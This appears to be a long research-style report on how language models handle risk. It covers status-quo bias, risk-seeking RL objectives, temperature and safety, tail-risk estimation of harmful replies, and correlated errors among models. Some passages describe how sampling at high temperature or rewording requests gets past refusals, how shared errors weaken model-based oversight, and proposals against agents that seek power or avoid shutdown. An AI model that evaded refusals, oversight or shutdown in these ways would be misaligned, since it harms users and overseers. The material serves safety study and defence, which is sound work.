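
### A preference for what already exists

Some apparent caution is a preference for leaving things as they are. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo. In one of their dilemmas, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

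The policy part of the study used 24 scenarios, on topics such as biodiversity and consumer freedom. Each scenario appeared at every trade-off size from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots supported about 70% of existing plans but only about 34% of identical new ones. Differences between chatbots accounted for 6.2% of the variation, so the chatbots share this tendency. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of it.

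Risk aversion doesn't explain this well. If pausing the turbines is the safer policy, a risk-averse adviser should favour it whether or not it is already in place. Changing a real policy does carry risks, which could justify some reluctance, but both versions of the prompt presented the same trade-off.

A simpler explanation is that chatbots tend to say no. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. In the turbine example, answering "no" to introducing the pause and "no" to repealing it both preserve the status quo. A tendency to say no could produce at least some of the bias that the Waterloo study found. A user can check for this by asking the model whether to adopt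 a policy and then whether to drop it. If it says no to both, its advice depends more on how the question is asked than on the policy.

### Why the results conflict

The type of model explains some of the disagreement between studies. Ge and colleagues found that the 20 models they tested fell into two groups, conversational and reasoning. The conversational models' choices depended on the order of the options, whether the question was framed in terms of gains or losses, and whether the odds were stated or had to be learned from a record of past outcomes. The reasoning models' choices changed little with any of these.

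This fits the lottery study, in which o1-mini was closer to risk neutrality than GPT-4o in every city, though only slightly in Dhaka. It also suggests that Buchanan and Foster, who tested models without reasoning, would have found less sensitivity to position and wording in models trained to reason.

Asking an ordinary model to reason before it answers can strengthen its bias towards one position. Buchanan and Foster found this in all four small models they tested, and in Llama 3.1 8B the bias became about 15 times as large. Writing a short explanation first seems to have led these models to justify the option they already favoured because of its position. The benefit that Ge and colleagues found therefore probably comes from the training, not from the extra text.

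Studies also use "risk" to mean different things. Buchanan and Foster's β, the r in the lottery study and Sun and colleagues' score are on different scales and can't be compared directly. A model could have a high β because it avoids variation in returns and still make aggressive triage decisions because it puts little weight on a missed emergency.

Finally, the money in these experiments is imaginary. Economists can pay people according to their choices, but a model has nothing to gain or lose from the portfolio it picks. Ouyang and colleagues raised the imaginary stake from $10 to $100 and $500. The models' ranking at $10 explained a little over half of the variation in their ranking at the higher amounts, so the order was only moderately stable. For a chatbot that gives financial advice, answers to hypothetical questions are reasonable to measure, because its advice is also text. An agent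 with a company's budget might behave differently. A direct test would give the same agent the same odds and instructions, once with play money and once with a small real account.

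## Does rewarding rare successes make a model explore more?

Tests with lotteries and portfolios measure how a finished model chooses. Its risk attitude can also come from the goal that developers set in training. In training, risk attitude is directly linked to variety, because rewarding rare successes encourages the model to keep trying unusual solutions.

### Why average reward narrows a model

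In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model attempts each problem several times, software checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The usual goal is to maximise average reward, which is the share of attempts that succeed if a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

That goal treats two correct solutions as equally good, but the learning process favours the common one. In a simple model with one logit per solution, each training step changes the logit of solution i in proportion to

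p_i × (r_i - average reward)

where r_i is the solution's reward. The factor p_i is there because the model learns only from what it samples. Suppose a model gives correct solution A 60% of the time, correct solution B 5% of the time and a wrong answer 35% of the time. The average reward is 0.65, so the push on A is 0.6 × 0.35, or 0.21, and the push on B is 0.0175. After one step of size 1, A rises to 69%. B falls to 4.8%, although it is correct, because A's logit rose much more.

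At the KL-penalized optimum described earlier, A and B would keep their original ratio, but a model partway through training may not be near that optimum.

### Counting the best of several attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose policy X solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves a second, while policy Y solves each 40% of the time.

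| Attempts per problem | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 64% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.4% |

Training for average reward would favour X. Y is far better for anyone who can make several attempts and recognise a correct one, for example with a proof checker. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer is better off with X.

If rewards vary in size, optimising for the best of several attempts also favours bolder attempts. In an example from *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), a policy draws a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A number x between 0 and 1 earns x², and anything above 1 earns nothing. With one attempt, the best mean for the curve is about 0.86, and about 8% of attempts exceed 1. With more attempts, the best mean moves closer to 1, because only one attempt needs to score well.

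### A risk-seeking objective

The same idea can be written as an attitude to risk. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward for each problem with

(1/h) ln E[exp(hR)]

where R is the reward of one attempt. This is the CARA certainty equivalent from the start of the report, with h = -α and reward in place of money. As h falls far below zero, the formula approaches the worst reward the model could get. Near zero it gives the average, and as h grows it approaches the best reward.

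For right-or-wrong rewards, it simplifies to (1/h) ln[1 + p(exp(h) - 1)]. The table shows the average of this value over the two problems.

| h | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| near 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Y overtakes X at an h of about 0.49, but only if the developer applies the formula to each problem separately. If the developer pooled the attempts at both problems first, the score would depend only on the overall success rate, and X would stay ahead at every h. With right-or-wrong rewards, "risk-seeking" training therefore mainly favors spreading success over more problems.

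Risk here means the spread of rewards across the model's own attempts, not gambles described in a prompt. A model that solved every problem on every attempt would get the top score at any value of h.

A positive h can also free a model from a mediocre habit. Suppose a model gives a fairly good answer worth 0.6 on 90% of attempts, a worthless answer on 9% and the best answer, worth 1, on 1%. The average reward is 0.55. Ordinary training pushes the fairly good answer's logit up by 0.045 and the best answer's by only 0.0045, so the best answer becomes rarer. With the risk-seeking objective, the bracket in the learning rule becomes

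(1/h) × (exp(h r_i) / E[exp(hR)] - 1)

At h = 8, the push on the best answer is +0.026, while the pushes on the other two are both negative.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a similar trap with 100 options. The policy started concentrated on an option worth 0.6, and the best option was worth 1. Only policies with h of 4 or more reached 1, while the rest stayed at 0.6. They also proved that a large enough h always makes the best option more likely at the next step, but that beyond some point a larger h slows learning.

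### What happens in real training

Most experiments compare new objectives with ordinary average-reward training or with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. In the table, scores are percentages, and k is 32 for the risk-seeking rows and 16 for the others.

| New objective | Model and test | Pass@1, standard | Pass@1, new | Pass@k, standard | Pass@k, new |
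|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six maths sets | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Risk-seeking | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths sets | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Risk-seeking | Qwen3-4B, six maths sets | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| Pass@8 | Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Pass@8 | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Pass@8 | Gemma 2 9B, easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |

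The new objectives raised pass@k in every row. On the MATH problems, Walder and Karkhanis found that pass@1 fell slightly. There was no such trade-off on the puzzles, because ordinary training had stalled with too few successes for the model to learn from. During that training the model found a correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% when it was trained with the pass@8 reward.

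Jiang and colleagues also found that risk-seeking training produced more distinct final answers than GRPO did. The risk-seeking model solved some problems that the GRPO model never solved, but occasionally failed on problems that the GRPO model always solved. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B still had lower pass@k at high k after risk-seeking training than before it.

These methods work largely by changing which problems the model learns most from. The next table shows how much weight each objective gives to a small improvement in p. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

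| Objective | p = 1% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, 1/√(p(1-p)) | 10.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Risk-seeking, h = 2 | 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Pass@8, 8(1-p)^7 | 7.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| Log of success rate, 1/p | 100 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes the objective in the last row and shows that a step towards a higher ln p is a sum of steps towards higher pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Average reward keeps only the pass@1 term. As h grows, the risk-seeking weights approach the same 1/p pattern. In practice, the method divides the learning signal by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number. With two small Qwen3 models, it matched or beat GRPO on four maths tests, and it improved pass@k over the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons.

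Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CurveRL* that the usual guarantees for maximum likelihood don't apply here. Those guarantees assume a fixed source of data, but a model in reinforcement learning generates its own data and changes as it learns. This is an objection to the theory, which the experimental gains don't depend on.

Developers can also use pass@k training first, to encourage exploration, and then switch to ordinary training. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. Pass@1 was 12.9% after ordinary training, 17.9% after pass@k training, and 30.8% after pass@k training followed by ordinary training. Much of the final gain came from cryptography puzzles, where the score rose from 14% to 97%. The 32-billion-parameter version had already mastered those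 puzzles with ordinary training, and the two-stage method raised its overall score only from 45.2% to 46.8%.

Rewarding just any variation doesn't produce the gains. When Chen and colleagues rewarded 10% to 50% of wrong answers as if they were right, performance fell, and it fell further as the percentage rose.

### Losing entropy

Training that favours common solutions reinforces itself, because the model samples those solutions more often, so they receive more of the reward and alternatives get fewer chances to succeed. In a training log in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent's next-token distribution fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If those figures use natural logarithms, the effective number of next tokens fell from 1.21 to 1.07.

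According to *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026), the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage (how much better than average the attempt turned out). Entropy falls when high-advantage tokens are mostly ones that were already likely, and it can rise when unlikely tokens have high advantage.

Adding a bonus for entropy is an obvious remedy, but the bonus is hard to tune. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.005 prevented early collapse and improved test results, but Chen and colleagues found that a weight of 0.005 could make the model break down altogether. Pass@k training kept entropy fairly high without this bonus.

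A model that has learned the right answer should be confident, so low entropy isn't always a sign of failure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the relationship between entropy and performance varied by task, and that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy. But more severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration.

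### New solutions or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models new solutions or only makes them use ones they already had more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in their base models. Their main evidence was that trained models did better when given one attempt, but base models matched or overtook them when given many.

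A later experiment fits this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each problem at least once in 64 sampled attempts. The problems were easy, however, and the paper also reports that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

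*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest counterexample. On one family of puzzles, a model solved none in 128 attempts at each, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. The early failures don't prove that the model could never have succeeded, but if each of the 100 test puzzles had 128 attempts, its average success rate before training is unlikely to have been much above 0.02%. An increase from that rate to 100% is hard to describe as merely polishing an existing skill.

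*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) found that much of the evidence for the original claim was weaker than it looked. Of nine published models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one clearly fell behind its base model at high k, and that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Length limits also distort the comparison because base models give rambling answers. In one test, the limit cut off 31% of a base model's answers, compared with 12% of the trained model's.

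Some losses were real. With a much longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8 and 11 percentage points with one attempt but lost about 2 points with 128 attempts. Two larger models showed no clear loss.

The losses came from a small group of problems. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other never. In each of the two small models, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from sometimes solved to never solved, and excluding those problems eliminated the loss. More than half of the answers to such problems were a single repeated mistake. Giving one model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution led to a correct answer in only 17% of attempts. Most other hard problems became easier.

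In a controlled experiment, GRPO cut the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 8.6. With 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems, the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. The GRPO losses are small, and only one of the four GRPO models gave statistically firm evidence of first moving ahead of the base model and then falling behind it. Overall, ordinary training mostly strengthens solutions the model can already find, but it can sometimes take a model well beyond them.

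### Exploration in bandit tasks

A multi-armed bandit task tests exploration more directly. The player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds and has to learn which pays best. Suppose machine A pays 40% of the time and machine B pays 60%, and a player tries each once, then always picks the machine with the better average so far. If A pays on its first try and B doesn't, which happens 16% of the time, the player never tries B again.

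*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that this kind of short-sighted play is common among language models, though some prompts help the strongest ones. The paper compares models trained on bandit tasks against standard strategies, such as one that gives a bonus to rarely tried machines. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on new kinds of bandit tasks than models trained to imitate examples.

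A model can settle too early without being risk-averse. Even a risk-neutral player should try uncertain machines early on, because the results can improve every later choice. A model that doesn't try them may be bad at keeping track of how uncertain each machine's payoff is. Raising the temperature would make it switch machines more often, but wouldn't direct the extra tries to the machines with the most uncertain payoffs.

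### Gamble choices and variety in the same model

No published study appears to measure both a model's choices between gambles and the diversity of its answers. The closest evidence is Buchanan and Foster's finding that temperature doesn't reorder a model's preferences, but this doesn't show whether training that makes a model's answers more varied also makes the model more willing to risk money.

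A direct test could train copies of one base model on the same maths problems with h at -2, 0 and 2. Each copy would then answer open-ended requests, to measure diversity, and choose between lotteries with stated odds, to measure risk attitude. If diversity rose with h but the lottery choices stayed the same, output diversity would be separate from risk attitude even when the training goal is risk-seeking. This seems more likely, because nothing in the maths problems would teach the model to prefer a gamble. If the copies with a higher h also chose riskier lotteries, the risk attitude in the training goal would have carried over to decisions that the training never covered.

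## Does conservative generation make a model safer and more predictable?

A developer who wants a dependable model may try to keep it to its most probable outputs by lowering the temperature or excluding low-probability tokens. Whether this works depends on what "dependable" means: that the same request always gets the same answer, that any one answer is unlikely to be harmful, or that a harmful answer is unlikely ever to appear, however many people use the model.

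A model can be predictable without being safe, like an agent that deletes the wrong file on every run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p - 1)², where p is its success rate over repeated runs. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

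### How small risks add up

The pass@k formula also gives the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful, if each answer independently has probability p of being harmful. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 63% over 10,000 answers and 99.3% over 50,000. The chance stays below 1% over 10,000 answers only if p is about 1 in a million or lower. People send language models billions of requests a day, so even a harm rate of 1 in a billion would produce a harmful answer on most days.

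### When a low temperature helps

Lowering the temperature makes a bad output rarer only if a better output is more probable. If a model chooses between one bad action and one good one, and the bad one is more probable, lowering the temperature makes the model choose the bad action more often.

| Setting | Bad action starts at 30% | Bad action starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 40% | 55% |
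| Temperature 1 | 30% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% | 69% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

Greedy decoding eliminates a bad action unless it is the most likely one, in which case the model always takes it. A bad action can be the most likely one even when the model usually chooses well, because several good actions may split the rest of the probability. For example, if a bad action has a probability of 30% and seven good actions have 10% each, the model chooses a good action 70% of the time at temperature 1 but never under greedy decoding.

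Suppose a developer has 100 kinds of request, each with one good and one bad action. The bad action has a probability of 30% in 90 of them and 60% in the other ten. Greedy decoding cuts the average rate of bad actions from 33% to 10%, but those ten kinds of request then produce the bad action every time, even if the user asks again.

Low temperature works best against harmful answers that require several unlikely tokens. Suppose an answer needs four tokens in a row, each with a 10% chance when the alternative has 90%. Its probability is 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1 and about 1 in 45 million at temperature 0.5. Min-p truncation at 0.1 wouldn't remove it, because each token's 10% probability is above the 9% cutoff.

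Low temperature seems to help models write secure code. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports that lowering a code model's temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised its score for secure code by 11.77%. The paper attributes this to vulnerable code often being among the model's low-probability outputs.

The results for refusing harmful requests are less clear. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, five times each. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed between repeats for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of replies, but Larsen suspects that some of those replies were too incoherent to count as compliance. Lower temperatures made the models more repeatable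 but not more likely to refuse. Gemma 3 12B, the most consistent of the four, also had the lowest refusal rate.

Refusals weaken at higher temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) took requests that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the replies were still coherent refusals. For 14.5% to 38% of the requests, depending on the model, at least one of ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. This comparison can only make sampling look worse, because it leaves out requests that the models answer under greedy decoding but sometimes refuse under sampling.

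Howard and colleagues also propose a way to keep both refusals and variety. The software starts with greedy decoding and, if the reply looks like a refusal, returns the greedy reply. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples at the high temperature. This method preserved 98.3% of the refusals and added 2% to 4% to the median response time for other requests. It does not block harmful requests that greedy decoding would answer.

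### Why one reply per request misses the tail

A harmful reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost never appear in a test that collects one reply per request. If a model gives no harmful reply in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the probability of one is about 3/n, so even 1,000 harmless replies are compatible with a risk of about 3 in 1,000.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1 for each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

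| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B have equal results in the greedy test but different results in the larger one. Part of the increase could come from errors by the judge model that labelled the replies. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if none did. The Olmo result suggests an error rate of at most about 1 in 50,000 on that model's replies, so judge errors probably don't explain most of the increase.

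### Forecasting risk from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score:

s = -ln(-ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

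ln(1/n) = a × s_n + b

Here s_n is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n.

Under this rule, every tenfold increase in n multiplies -ln p by the same factor. Suppose p is 0.01% at the threshold for the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts and 0.1% at the threshold for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. Then -ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives a threshold of about 0.6% for 1 in 10,000 prompts, and once more gives about 2% for 1 in 100,000.

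The researchers use the line to forecast the highest p among n prompts, the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen value, and the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one reply. That last chance is 1 minus the product of the (1 - p) terms, which allows the risk to differ between prompts.

The main test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

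These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies and counted any that contained a key term. The forecasts of the highest p in that test were off by 0.17 on average. In multiple-choice tests of behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had a p above 0.5.

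A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. The method also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, which fails if users find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. A forecast from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests is for a deployment a million times the size of the test.

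### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

The forecasts need accurate values of p, and ordinary sampling is an expensive way to get them. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw replies from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the modification:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(y_i) × p(y_i) / q(y_i)

Here k is the number of replies, and h(y_i) is 1 if the judge labels reply y_i harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model produces y_i with probability p(y_i), and the modified copy produces it with probability q(y_i). Because the replies are sampled from the copy, q cancels in the average, leaving the sum of p(y) over all harmful replies, which is the probability the researchers want. This requires that the copy be able to produce every harmful reply that the original could.

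For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the copy gives one 1 time in 5. If the correction is the same for every harmful reply, each counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 replies from the copy, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply.

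The estimates generally matched ordinary estimates from 10,000 replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. But the ordinary estimates are a weak check at that level, because a reply that rare has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 attempts, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful replies from the comparison.

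They also reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply rose from less than 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from everyone who asks the same thing. Estimates from a random 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the highest risks among the rest. But both groups could include versions of the same request, which makes this test easier than predicting the risk from new topics.

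The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also relies on the judge. The experiments covered only single replies from fairly small models that don't reason before answering.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

On a busy server, greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same request, though it should always give the same one. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

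Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A different order alters the last digits of the logits. If the top two tokens are almost tied, greedy decoding may then pick a different token than before, and the rest of the answer continues from different text.

Willison (2025) quotes a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies changing server load, which changes the batch size, as the main cause. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the seed affects only the sampling.

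Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these kernels produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes generating text at normal speed, verifying it, and redoing any part that fails. The overhead of this method depends on how many requests need repeatable answers.

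Besides batch size, the number and type of processors and the numerical precision can change greedy outputs, according to experiments cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). A company that needs to reproduce an answer exactly should therefore record the hardware and software as well as the prompt. Reproducing an answer is useful for debugging and audits, but it doesn't improve the answer.

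### When one model repeats its mistakes

Repeatable answers also hide uncertainty. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%, a few samples will probably include both, while greedy decoding shows only the first. Many systems use this variation by sampling several answers and taking the most common one.

However, agreement between samples is weak evidence of correctness, because a model can make the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers match the wrong greedy answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that reasoning makes repeated mistakes more common among the errors that remain. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely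 to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%.

Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7. On that set of maths problems, voting therefore remained about as useful as before relative to the room for improvement.

### When different models fail together

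Asking several models may not avoid one model's repeated mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. That baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of that pattern, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

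Forecasts show a similar problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, although that range comes from earlier research.

The effect on a panel of judges is easy to calculate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the formula

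effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × c)

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models, from seven families, had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging how pairs of sentences relate. That makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

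Kohli compared nine models with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed with each other, they differed from that view 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these disagreements may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

The next table compares majority votes with the best single model. Three rows come from Kohli's tests, and the last comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

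| Task | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. Voting may still help a user who doesn't know which model is best, because it protects against choosing a poor one. In the legal test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

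Pairwise correlations can also miss the risk that all the models fail at once. If three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are uncorrelated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this risk for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of 330 maths questions, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The gap is uncertain because it rests on 17 questions. But no vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on that test.

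### Models that check other models

Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

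Choosing a checker from another company helps less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept the same false claim:

p_1 p_2 + c × √(p_1 (1 - p_1) p_2 (1 - p_2))

Here p_1 and p_2 are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and c is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20% and c is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering c to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while cutting both error rates to 10% at the original c reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors more than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

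Their experiments with 15 open models are consistent with this. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent and match the other's.

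## Should AI agents be made averse to risk, and can they be?

Researchers have made two main proposals for how AI agents should choose between safe and risky actions. One is that an agent should share its user's attitude to risk, within responsible limits. The other is that an agent should be very cautious about resources of its own, so that even if it had bad goals, it would prefer modest, reliable pay to a gamble on seizing power.

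### Matching the user's attitude

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Clatterbuck and colleagues consider how to calibrate an agent's risk attitude to its user's and how to limit the attitudes it can adopt. Calibration makes sense when the user bears the risk. A 25-year-old saving for retirement and an 80-year-old living on savings may reasonably want different portfolios, and an agent with one fixed attitude to risk will serve at least one of them badly. Limits matter when the risk falls on other people, because an agent that copies a reckless user could cause serious harm, and it may then be hard to say who is responsible.

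The agent also has to find out its user's attitude to risk. It could ask the user to choose between a few lotteries, but it might instead guess from other facts about them. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which two models labelled investors as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse based on short descriptions. Both models tended to label men as risk-loving and women as risk-averse. Research on people finds that men are more willing to take risks on average, but the average doesn't reliably predict one client's attitude. An adviser that relied on it would put too many bonds in the portfolio of a woman who is comfortable with risk.

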